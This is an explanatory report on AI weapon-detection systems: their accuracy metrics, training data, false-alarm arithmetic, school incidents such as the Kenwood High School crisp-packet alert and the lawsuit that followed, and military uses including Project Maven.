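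Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance with average precision (AP). They rank all its boxes from the highest confidence score to the lowest, work out precision and recall after each box, and take the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose there are five handguns, and the detector draws four boxes that are, in order, correct, correct, wrong and correct. Each correct box raises recall by 0.2, and precision at those three points is 1, 1 and 0.75. The two handguns that the detector misses add nothing, so the average precision is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.55.

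Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these values over all classes, such as handguns, rifles and knives. Papers often multiply AP and mAP by 100. "AP50" counts a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, whereas a stricter measure averages the results for minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95. The choice of measure greatly affects scores for small weapons. The best detector that Salazar González and colleagues tried on the Seville camera scored 40.8 on AP50 and 14.6 on the stricter measure.

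### Staged, film and synthetic pictures

Footage of real armed attacks is scarce, so researchers have trained detectors on other images of guns. For *Automated Detection of Firearms and Knives in a CCTV Image* (2016), Grega, Matiolański and colleagues recorded an actor with security cameras. Yellapragada and colleagues point out that every video shows the same man in the same room. A later collection has 51,000 labelled pictures, but most come from a database of guns in films, where the lighting is good and the weapon is easy to see.

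Salazar González and colleagues measured how much the source of the pictures affects detection. They trained the same kind of detector on different mixtures of pictures and tested each version on two sets. One set contained pictures from the web, mostly with the gun close to the camera. The other came from the security camera at the entrance to a university building during the staged attack. The table gives the AP50 of each version on both sets.

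| Training pictures | Web pictures | Seville camera |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 from the web | 88.1 | 11.2 |
| 4,118 from two other Seville cameras | 3.4 | 35.9 |
| Both | 90.7 | 36.6 |
| 1,983 synthetic pictures only | 10.2 | 0.3 |
| Synthetic pictures first, then both real sets | 91.4 | 40.8 |

The detector trained on web pictures scores very well on similar pictures but very poorly on the security camera. Adding frames from two other cameras in the same building to its training data more than tripled its score there, even though the frames came from a staged attack. A buyer could collect similar training frames by recording volunteers with replica guns on the site's own cameras.

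A game engine can produce synthetic pictures and label every weapon automatically. The Seville team modelled part of a city and a school, had armed characters walk through them, and labelled a weapon whenever a virtual camera could see at least 70% of it. Training on synthetic pictures alone failed. Training on a synthetic set from the company Edgecase before the real pictures raised the score by about four points, but using 2,500 of the team's own synthetic pictures lowered the score slightly, to 35.5.

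Training on synthetic images first and then on real ones seems to work better than mixing the two. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) cites an earlier experiment on image models that reached the same conclusion. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) attributes the weakness of synthetic training to differences between synthetic and real images in object appearance, camera sensor, background and scene layout.

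A few real pictures can close much of this gap. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Enhancing Egocentric Hand-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) studied hands holding objects in video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. Training only on synthetic pictures lowered average precision by 30% to 40%, depending on the data set. On one set, adapting the model with unlabelled real pictures cut the gap from 35% to 12%, and adding a small number of labelled ones cut it to about 1%. Hands are large and close to the camera in such video, so detecting a handgun on the far side of a car park may require many more real pictures.

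### What happens on real crime footage

Yellapragada and colleagues collected images from three sources to test whether detectors trained on staged scenes work on real crimes. The real footage came from 57 robbery videos and 17 shooting videos in UCF-Crime, a public collection. The team trained five detectors on each source separately, then on pairs of sources, and tested them on the third. The scores below are the best AP50 for handguns in each test.

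| Test pictures | Number | Average handgun size | Trained on the same source | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monash, staged crimes | 2,857 | 25 pixels | 91.7 | 61.2 |
| Seville, staged attack | 3,294 | 47 pixels | 48.9 | 27.3 |
| UCF-Crime, real robberies and shootings | 1,616 | 16 pixels | 57.4 | 11.7 |

A detector trained only on staged scenes could hardly find handguns in real crimes. The real videos are just 320 by 240 pixels, the handguns in them are tiny, and hands hide many of them. People were also much harder to find in the real footage, where the best score fell from 89.5 to 64.4 and two of the five detectors scored below 20. A system that searches for handguns only around people would therefore have missed many of the gunmen at the first step.

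Handgun size doesn't fully explain the scores, because the handguns in the Seville pictures are the largest of the three sets and the scores there are still low. The researchers suggest those scores are low because only a third of the pictures contain a handgun, while many show knives, torches or larger guns, which the detectors had to treat as background.

Training on staged scenes first did not improve detection in real footage. The team took five detectors pretrained on general photographs, trained them on the two staged sets and then trained them on the real footage. Four did worse than detectors that skipped the staged sets, and the fifth did equally well. The Seville result is consistent with this because its staged frames came from the same building as the test. Staged images help when they come from the place where the detector will be used, but may not help otherwise.

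Detectors also struggle when a hand covers most of the gun. The model with the best overall score on the real footage, 57.4, scored only 23.3 on pictures with partly hidden handguns. Another model with nearly the same overall score scored 44.1 on them. There were only 34 such pictures, so the ranking of the two could easily change, but a single average clearly doesn't show large differences like these.

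### Why average precision does not give alarms per day

Average precision combines results at every threshold, but a system in service runs at only one. The best Seville detector had an AP50 of 40.8. At a threshold of 0.99, it found 250 of the 1,513 weapons in the test frames and made 25 false detections, giving a precision of 91% and a recall of 17%. Neither figure can be determined from the AP50 alone.

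Weapons also appear far more often in test sets than in footage from real cameras. Olmos and colleagues tested a detector on 304 pictures with pistols and 304 without. It found every pistol but wrongly reported a pistol in 57 of the pictures without one, so its precision was 84%. If only one picture in 1,000 showed a pistol, the same error rates would produce about 187 false detections for each correct one, and precision would fall to 0.5%. About 99% of the Monash and UCF-Crime pictures contain a handgun, so tests on them hardly measure how often a detector reports a handgun when there is none.

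Salazar González and colleagues measured false detections by running their detectors on 20,260 frames from the entrance camera on a normal day with no weapons. The best detector made 209, or about one for every 97 frames, and some of them were on bicycles, phones and keys. A system that checks two frames per second examines 172,800 a day, so at this rate a single camera would produce nearly 1,800 false detections a day. There would be fewer separate alarms, since one bicycle can cause a long run of detections, and the camera would see fewer people at night. The researchers recommended requiring a detection in several successive frames and adding a classifier for common objects.

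A detector that makes fewer false detections may also miss more weapons. One trained only on 2,500 synthetic pictures made 26 false detections on the same frames, but it found only two of the 1,513 weapons in the staged attack. A buyer should therefore ask for both the share of staged weapons found and the number of false alarms per camera per day over several ordinary weeks, both measured at the same threshold on the site's own cameras.

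### Concealed weapons and thermal cameras

An ordinary camera records light from the outermost surface, so a pistol under a coat doesn't appear in the image, and better training can't change that. At most, a model could learn to recognise a bulge or an unusual way of walking, which a phone or a bad knee could also cause.

A thermal camera records heat, so a weapon under thin clothing may show up as a patch with a different temperature. *DEF-YOLO* (2025), which adapts the YOLO object detector to this task, explains that a concealed metal weapon cools much faster than the body. The weapon's visibility depends on this temperature difference, so a thick coat would weaken the contrast, as would a pistol warming up against the skin. Thermal cameras also tend to have fewer pixels than ordinary ones. With a common width of 640 pixels and a 90-degree view, a handgun 20 m away spans only 3 pixels.

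*Recent Advances in Video Analytics for Rail Network Surveillance* describes concealed weapons as a challenge for both ordinary and thermal cameras, and names millimetre-wave sensors, which use radio waves that pass through clothing, as the leading alternative. An active scanner sends waves at a person and records the reflection, while a passive one picks up the radiation that people and objects give off and produces a noisier, less detailed picture. X-rays penetrate further, but operators are gradually phasing out their use on people because of the health risk, according to *Automated detection and classification of concealed objects using infrared thermography*.

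### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems use newer detectors, but researchers often train and test them on different collections of pictures. DEF-YOLO, for example, has its own thermal data set. A ranking by published scores would therefore reflect differences between the pictures as much as between the detectors. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) says that no public model is robust enough for general weapon detection in surveillance, so its developers trained their own. They combined two public data sets and merged all weapons into one class, which avoids confusing, say, a pistol with a revolver. They also included pictures of phones, wallets, cards and banknotes as examples of what not to report. With a single class, however, an officer who receives an alert can't tell from the label whether to expect a knife or a rifle.

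Other researchers have added vision-language models, as in the recent traffic systems. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that stores a series of frames and has such a model produce a security report in two stages. The system also covers blunt weapons common in India, which foreign data sets leave out. A report that mentions a quarrel or a uniform could help a guard more than a box labelled "weapon". But the model works from the same few pixels as the detector, and it can produce a fluent description even when those pixels show too little to support it.

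These models often need no special training, but their performance depends on the footage. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) tested several on surveillance videos with and without violence. They did well on one set of 2,000 videos and less well on another. The experiment did not cover weapons, which are harder to detect in at least one respect, because a handgun fills much less of the picture than a fight does.

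Vision-language models are also better at naming an object than at locating it. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, used them to recognise military vehicles that are rare in training data. Because the models struggled to locate the vehicles, the researchers used an object detector to draw the boxes and a vision-language model to name what was inside. The same method might suit armed people, but a pistol provides far less visual detail than a tank.

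### Detection from drones

Much aerial work also concerns large equipment. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (2026) uses 1,700 drone pictures with more than 4,100 labels for military objects such as artillery, and compares how well one small YOLO model performs on thermal, greyscale, night-vision and obscured images. In *Design of a Security Concept Utilizing BVLOS Flights and YOLO-Based Object Detection*, Bacik, Hric and Perdukova (2025) focus on detecting armed people instead. They propose guarding critical infrastructure with drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, and they prepared a special data set to train the detector.

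Seen from above, a person's head and shoulders may cover most of a pistol, while a rifle carried across the body can remain visible. Weapons also span fewer pixels as the camera gets higher. A drone 100 m up that looks straight down with the 1,920-pixel, 90-degree camera covers a strip 200 m wide, in which a handgun spans 2 pixels and a rifle about 9. A 10-degree lens increases these to 22 and about 99 pixels but narrows the strip to 17.5 m. The operator can use the wide view to find people and then zoom in on one of them, but loses sight of everyone else.

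## From alert to police response in schools and public places

Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* estimates that hundreds of US school buildings have some form of AI weapon detection, though data is scarce. Omnilert, one of the main suppliers of detection software for existing security cameras, says it alone serves more than 600 schools. Some hospitals and transit systems also use such software. Most of these cameras rarely or never record a gun, so almost all the alerts people receive are false alarms.

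### Why almost every alert is false

The public schools of Baltimore County in Maryland run Omnilert's software on about 9,500 cameras. Suppose that each camera's pictures get one judgement a second, "gun" or "no gun", for 12 hours a day. That makes 9,500 × 43,200, or about 410 million judgements a day. If the software is wrong only once in 100 million judgements, it still raises about four false alarms a day, or 1,498 a year. Now suppose that one real gun appears in front of a camera in that year, and that recall is 90%. On average the system then raises 0.9 correct alerts a year, and

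precision = 0.9 / (0.9 + 1,498) = 0.06%,

or about one correct alert in 1,700. Only the number of cameras is real, and the rates are illustrative. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Correct alerts a year | False alarms a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 1,498 | 0.06% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 1 | 1,498 | 0.07% |
| The software makes a tenth of the false alarms | 0.9 | 150 | 0.6% |
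| Ten real guns appear instead of one | 9 | 1,498 | 0.6% |
| A person rejects 99% of the false alarms | 0.9 | 15 | 6% |

Better recall barely improves precision here because there are so few guns to find. The speed rule for traffic that Harborne and colleagues tested in London wrongly reported congestion in 23% of uncongested clips, but three out of four of its reports were correct because nearly half of all the clips showed a jam. A weapon detector that errs once in 100 million judgements is far more accurate, but almost all its reports are wrong because guns are so much rarer than jams.

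Requiring a second frame to confirm the first will not bring the error rate this low if mistakes persist, as they do while a hand holds a crisp packet at the same angle. If its errors were independent, a detector that is wrong on one frame in 10,000 would be wrong on two in a row once in 100 million, or about four times a day across the district. If it repeats its mistake half the time, it is wrong on two in a row once in 20,000, or about 20,000 times a day.

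The 410 million judgements also amount to far fewer than 410 million independent chances of error, because a camera pointed at an empty corridor produces the same easy picture thousands of times. False alarms cluster on occasions such as a fancy-dress day, which may put dozens of toy weapons in view within an hour. A yearly average is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a district will get on its worst day.

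Baltimore County's real figures fit the pattern. According to The Baltimore Banner, a 2025 examination of the system by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that staff had received thousands of alerts since the district bought the software in 2023, and that fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. Lon Engel, a lawyer suing the district, told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*, that the county has 12 false positives a day. He has an interest in a high number, but 12 a day for two years would make nearly 9,000 alerts, which is consistent with "thousands".

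According to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*, Engel's lawsuit presents the inspector general's figure as a finding that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. This slightly overstates the finding, because an alert about a police officer's real pistol would be correct but would still require no call to the police.

### Who looks at the picture

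The last row of the table shows why suppliers put a person between the software and the police. ZeroEyes, another large supplier, employs military and police veterans in its own operations centre. The company told Undark that their screens stay blank until the software reports a gun and that they never see a live camera feed. A reviewer therefore judges the picture without having seen what the person was doing a minute earlier. If she thinks the threat is real, she sends the police and the school a description of the person, the type of gun and the last known location. ZeroEyes (2026) advertises that the alert can go out as little as three to five seconds after detection, which leaves her very little time to examine the picture.

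In Baltimore County, two groups of people review an alert. Omnilert's monitoring staff look first, and if they approve the image, they forward it to the district with a short video and the camera's location. District safety officials then validate or cancel the alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

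By the time reviewers see a picture, the software has already reported a gun, and a delay might lead to deaths. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, told The Washington Post for *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) that he expects a person in that position to err towards calling the object a weapon, which would be automation bias. In the same article, Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said that school superintendents and police chiefs want the alert even "if you have a fraction of a doubt". By his account, reviewers send alerts for doubtful pictures on purpose because the customers fear a miss more than a false alarm.

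Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of the opposite danger, alarm fatigue. At the illustrative rates above, someone who checked every alert in the county would reject more than 1,600 pictures for each real gun. After that many false alarms, the reviewer might reject the picture of the real gun too.

### What ZeroEyes's figures leave out

An executive of ZeroEyes told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that the company had sent clients about 4,000 alerts so far in 2026. More than 160 of them, or about 4%, had led police to apprehend someone, though not necessarily to make an arrest.

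The 4% is not the system's precision, because police may have apprehended people who turned out to have no gun, and some people with real guns may have left before anyone arrived. Some alerts may also never have been meant for the police. A security officer at a Las Vegas school that uses the system told KTNV that the school hears of anything "somewhat suspicious". ZeroEyes (2026) describes an alert to a Californian school about a pupil with a plastic water gun, which the company presents as a success because the school could handle it without the police.

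The company also claims more than 1,000 confirmed gun detections since 2023. In a January 2026 announcement, it described them as real-world firearm detections, but its spokesperson told Undark that the total covers "fake and real guns". The total averages roughly 350 a year over three years, far below the 4,000 alerts of 2026, although the customer base has grown and the two figures may measure different things.

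The published figures do not give the number of the 4,000 alerts that showed a real gun carried by someone not allowed to carry it, which is needed to calculate precision. They also omit the number of pictures that reviewers rejected, which would show how often the software errs before anyone checks it. Recall is even harder to calculate because no one has a list of the guns that passed the cameras undetected.

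Outside schools, a correct detection may not show an offence. Many US states allow people to carry guns openly in the street, so a reviewer who is certain she sees a pistol must still judge whether the person carrying it is threatening anyone.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Taki Allen, 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County with three friends after football practice, waiting for a lift home. He had eaten a bag of Doritos and put the empty packet in his pocket. The school district gives these times for what happened next.

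| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

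Police pointed guns at Allen, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. He told The Baltimore Banner that they found only the bag (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon*).

Omnilert's reviewers had approved the image. A company spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still take the bag for a gun. Allen, who was shown the image by the police, disagreed: "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge. But the three people who reviewed it for the district decided within two minutes that there was no weapon.

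The second review corrected the first, but police still came. Eleven minutes after the cancellation, the principal passed on the original alert by another route. By the time the report reached the officers, it described a suspicious person with a weapon and omitted the cancellation.

### What the inspector general found

According to the inspector general's November 2025 report, the principal's mistake was partly due to viewing the alert on a phone. The principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that anyone zooming in on the student's hand this way could overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

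Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five in the school system and ten in the county police. Any of them could set off a response with a phone call, and one who had missed the cancellation did. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. WMAR-2 News also reports a finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

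Charles County, elsewhere in Maryland, also uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team, so a principal can't forward one by mistake. Its head of school safety told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives. This probably means that no false alarm had got past the team, since it would be unusual for the software to go two years without mistaking a phone for a gun.

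The district told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it provided no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not confirm the training. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had trained nobody individually. The district accepted the recommendations, which include training senior staff and the police twice a year, and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

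The inspector general disagreed with the company about what had set off the alert. The inspector general's report concluded that the software had responded to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and had not detected "a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". Allen was holding an unidentified item near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The press accounts do not describe how the investigators or Omnilert established which part of the image set off the alert. Both explanations are plausible to someone looking at the image, but inspecting it can't show which pixels the model relied on.

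The inspector general also examined complaints that the software picks out students of colour more often than others, and reported that it "did not show any bias" because it considers only a moving object and takes no account of race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejected this finding. He questioned the technology's use on Black people, especially those with dark skin, and asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white.

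A detector's error rate could vary with skin colour even if nobody gave it any information on race, because it works from pixels, and the contrast between a dark object and the hand around it depends partly on the colour of the hand. Checking this would require comparing false alarms for people with lighter and darker skin who hold the same objects, and neither press account mentions such a test. The same objection applies to ZeroEyes's claim that its system carries no risk of such bias because it does not recognise faces. A test of the software could not answer Davis's question about the principal, which concerns a person's decision.

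### The students' lawsuit

Allen and his three friends sued on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* lists the defendants as Omnilert, the county, its board of education, police officers, the principal and the district's director of school safety. The claims include unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest and negligence. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

According to the complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. If so, the rating was far higher than the chance that the alert was right, because fewer than one in a hundred of the county's alerts needed the police. A principal who read it as a probability would have had good reason to be frightened.

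The first reports described only the search of Allen, but the complaint covers the treatment of all four boys. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the complaint's account, in which at least six police cars arrived and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the boys, then handcuffed and searched all four. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun*, which draws on body-camera footage, reports that police detained all four but searched only one. The students also allege that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. One officer allegedly told them as he left, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem".

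Much may depend on what the principal knew. Engel says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the district said in 2025 that she was unaware of it. The inspector general's account of the phone screen supports the district's version. The complaint alleges that the system sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert, and that the principal opened the old alert more than ten minutes later, took a screenshot and sent it to the school's police officer. It also cites messages with laughing emojis that she and the officer exchanged afterwards.

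The students want damages and a court order that stops the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. The district and the police declined to comment. Omnilert apologised for the students' fear and said it would answer the complaint in court. The company told WMAR-2 that its system forwards anything that could be a firearm "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Retraining alone would not settle the design question of whether the software could enforce a cancellation, for example by blocking the old picture once someone cancels the alert.

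Allen went into therapy and avoids the benches where the police found him, his grandfather said in 2025.

### A missed gun and a clarinet

Nine months before the Kenwood alert, Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville but raised no alarm during a shooting. On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student went from a restroom to the cafeteria and fired ten shots in 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old girl, wounded another student and then shot himself. Omnilert told Undark that the gunman had not shown the weapon "within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". It has since advised schools to switch the software on for every suitable camera, which suggests that some cameras at Antioch may have been running without it.

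Better software would not have helped if no camera had a usable view of the gun. The 90% recall in the calculation above covers only guns visible on camera. If a third of attackers had a gun in view of a suitable camera before they began shooting, the system would warn of 0.9 × 1/3, or 30%, of attacks. The warning may also come too late. An attacker who draws his gun in the cafeteria and fires for 17 seconds will have nearly finished by the time the police have read the alert.

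On 9 December 2025 a ZeroEyes alert put Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, into lockdown. The police report, as quoted by The Washington Post, describes a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon held "in the position of a shouldered rifle". An officer searched classrooms and found nothing. Dispatchers then told him the rifle might be a band instrument, based on a closer look at the picture. He went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet, dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day. The boy said he hadn't realised how he was holding it.

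The costume made the mistake easier to understand. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County school on lockdown* (2025) reports that the student also wore a tactical vest, which the school's message to parents left out. One mother complained that people were joking about tubas because they did not know about the vest, and she thought the system had done its job. However, the vest and camouflage are as consistent with a soldier's costume as with an attacker. A reviewer with one picture and a few seconds has little chance of learning that it is dress-up day, though someone in the school office would have known.

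In Florida, dispatchers passed the correction to the officer before he met the boy. At Kenwood, the cancellation went to people's phones, but the officers who came did not have it. This may be why the Florida boy only had to answer some questions, although both alerts were false.

"We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," Alaimo said of the clarinet, adding that it was better to send the police than not to. The Florida superintendent also said that the system had worked as intended. The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that after Kenwood, Omnilert called its alert a "false positive" but said that the system had responded as designed. These statements can all be true, because the design only requires the software to pass a suspicious picture to a person. By that standard, almost any false alarm counts as correct operation, so the claim does not show whether a school is safer with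 the system than without it.

### Evolv and the Federal Trade Commission

A US regulator has already acted against Evolv, which sells weapon scanners that use electromagnetic sensors instead of cameras. People entering a building walk between two pillars containing the sensors, and software flags items it classifies as possible weapons. The scanner can find a gun inside a backpack, which a camera can't, but it doesn't screen anyone who comes in by another door.

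A scanner also makes far fewer checks than a camera system, roughly one for each person who enters, and a false alarm usually leads to a bag search by staff who are already there. Scanners can therefore have a much higher rate of false alarms and still be usable. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that many districts with the most popular systems get repeated alarms from spiral notebooks, water bottles and instrument cases. Some districts tell students to hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through. Schools can lower the sensitivity, but then they risk missing guns and knives.

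In 2022 a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through Evolv scanners and later attacked a classmate with it, according to the police. Utica's high school later replaced its scanners with ordinary metal detectors. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, cited the case when it accused Evolv of deceiving customers about how reliably its scanners find weapons. Under a November 2024 settlement, Evolv may no longer make unsupported claims about its products, and it had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company did not admit wrongdoing. It later reported that five of the 65 eligible districts had cancelled.

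The FTC's case was about what Evolv had told its customers. It does not show that the scanners are useless, and they have found loaded guns in students' bags. The settlement also does not bind the companies that sell camera software. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* notes that Omnilert has advertised its system as able to tell guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. Customers need the system's error rates to check such a claim.

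### Whether the systems prevent shootings

Undark concludes from a 2024 paper in the *Security Journal* that there is almost no independent evidence that AI weapon detection has prevented a school shooting. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote the paper, told the magazine that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they perform in the real world.

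Attacks are so rare in any one school that their absence is weak evidence that detectors prevent them. Suppose, for illustration, that one school in 2,000 suffers an armed attack each year. Among 600 schools, there would be an average of 0.3 attacks a year, and the chance of a year with none would be about 74% even if the detectors had no effect. Over ten years, the chance of no attacks would fall to about 5%. Even after ten years without an attack, the schools that bought detectors may also have hired guards or locked more doors, which could explain the result.

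Guns found are easier to count than shootings prevented. In March 2026, an AI detector in Nashville picked up a loaded handgun in a 17-year-old student's backpack, and police arrested the student. Finding the gun was useful, but students bring guns to school for various reasons, so confiscating one does not always prevent a shooting.

Schools could count the staged weapons and false alarms that a system reports, and time how long an alert takes to reach a police car. Little of this data is public. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as a gun* that Seminole County's school district pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription and would not disclose whether the system had ever stopped a threat. Jacobs also found few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes.

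False alarms can affect policing beyond the day they occur. The Chicago Office of Inspector General (2021) studied ShotSpotter, a system of street microphones that reports gunshots to the police. The office found that some officers had cited how often they believed alerts occurred in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting someone down. If police treat camera alerts the same way, a badly placed camera could give a school a reputation for guns, which officers could then cite when stopping its students.

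Lawmakers are acting faster than researchers. Blad reports that in March 2026 at least three states were considering bills to require weapon detection at the entrances of all public schools, and Georgia's bill had passed the lower house. No federal agency tracks which schools use AI detection, so there is no national record to compare their false alarms, confiscated guns or shootings against.

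## Military use of detections, and what carrying a weapon means in the law of war

The police who pointed guns at Taki Allen could search him, find only a crisp packet and let him go. In a war, someone who acts on a drone's detection may never meet the person detected. The law of war also allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, but a correct detection of a rifle doesn't show whether the person holding it is an enemy fighter.

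Armed forces use detections for three purposes.

| Use | What the detector supplies | What other sources add | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding a base | A person, weapon or face on a camera | Radar, a closer look from a drone, a list of known faces | Guards and military police |
| Building an intelligence picture | Labelled objects, each with a place and time | Radio intercepts, satellite images, reports from people | Analysts and the commanders they brief |
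| Nominating targets | An object or person that may become a target | Intelligence files, available weapons, legal advice | A commander |

### Guarding a base

In 2024, Blue Grass Army Depot, a munitions store in Kentucky, tested Scylla, a commercial program that looks for weapons, faces and unusual behaviour in video from security cameras and drones. Chris Willoughby, who manages the depot's electronic security, told WEKU (2024) that staff could link Scylla to systems that lock doors, alert dispatchers and send pictures to the police. According to the U.S. Army's *AI-PROPELLED SECURITY*, the developers also wanted radar because it works at night and in bad weather, although it gives many false alarms on its own.

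Stars and Stripes (2024) quotes a warning that describes an intruder as "a known bad actor with presumed hostile intent". Camera footage alone cannot establish either claim. The system presumably identified the man by matching his face with a list, since the program includes facial recognition, but his hostile intent is an assumption. In peacetime, guards can still challenge the intruder, and domestic law governs when they may shoot.

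The published results are brief. In April 2024 an official quoted by DVIDS (2024), the US military's media service, said accuracy was around 97% in testing. Willoughby said the tests had shown a probability of detection "above 96% accuracy standards", according to a Defense Department account on the website of Joint Base San Antonio. Stars and Stripes reports that 96% is the department's standard, so Willoughby's figure may be the pass mark rather than the measured result.

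These figures come from officials involved in the trial, which makes them better evidence than a seller's claims, but the accounts don't include the number of attempts. If the software found 24 intruders out of 25, its true probability of detection, also called recall, could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%. If it found 960 out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. The figures also don't separate armed intruders from unarmed ones. Willoughby said that false alarms had fallen significantly but gave no rate.

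The 97% figure also predates the harder part of the trial. Putnam (2024) reports in *Huntsville Center begins phase 2 of testing AI security systems at BGAD* that 14 May was the start of tests among dense vegetation and near the perimeter with traffic in the background.

In one demonstration, the software detected an armed person climbing a water tower a mile away. With the 1,920-pixel, 90-degree camera used in earlier examples, a 90 cm rifle at that distance would span about half a pixel. For the rifle to span 20 pixels, the camera would need a field of view of only about 3 degrees, so the detection depended on a zoom lens or a drone already pointing at the tower.

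### Building an intelligence picture

*A Dynamic Data Driven Approach for Explainable Scene Understanding*, by Daniels and Metaxas (2022), describes how a drone could help decide whether enemy forces control an area. It would look for weapons, vehicles, buildings and bystanders, estimate how likely the area is to contain an enemy base, and send a report to people who would decide whether to attack, keep watching or ignore the area. If the scene looked unlike anything in its training data, the system would prompt a person for help. The paper only proposes this application, and its case study used indoor scenes.

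Such a picture usually combines many sources. A detector may report a lorry's place and time, and an intercepted radio message may indicate whose it is, much as the radar image of a Russian unit helped explain the Belgorod traffic jam. Preece and Cerutti write that machines are good at handling large volumes of data, while people contribute sociocultural awareness and broad background knowledge. An analyst may know, for example, that shepherds in a district carry rifles. Preece and Cerutti also imagined an unmanned headquarters near the front, staffed by "virtual staff officers", with people elsewhere making the key final decisions.

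A guard at a base who sees a clear picture can dismiss a false alarm at once, but a wrong label in an intelligence database may stay there for years, until somebody uses it to choose a target.

### Project Maven from 2017 to late 2026

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to detect, label and track objects and people in surveillance footage. Cameron Stanley, a former head of the project who became the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a 2026 demonstration that people watching screens for 16 hours a day got tired and missed things. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting to date Maven's first use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it.

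Maven then grew from a set of detectors into the Maven Smart System, which displays data from many sources on one map and supports strike planning. According to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Palantir received a five-year contract worth up to $480 million in May 2024, and the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional command was using the system by March 2026.

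On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a regular place in the defence budget. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, under an agreement of 1 October. *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Coast Guard included it in its modernisation plans in November.

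Stanley's demonstration shows how a detection can lead to a strike. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), a user clicks on the map to create a detection and moves it into a workflow. The system proposes courses of action and helps officials identify the best aircraft or other weapon for the job. They select an option and send it forward for action without leaving the system. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that the proposals can cover the direction of attack and the munitions.

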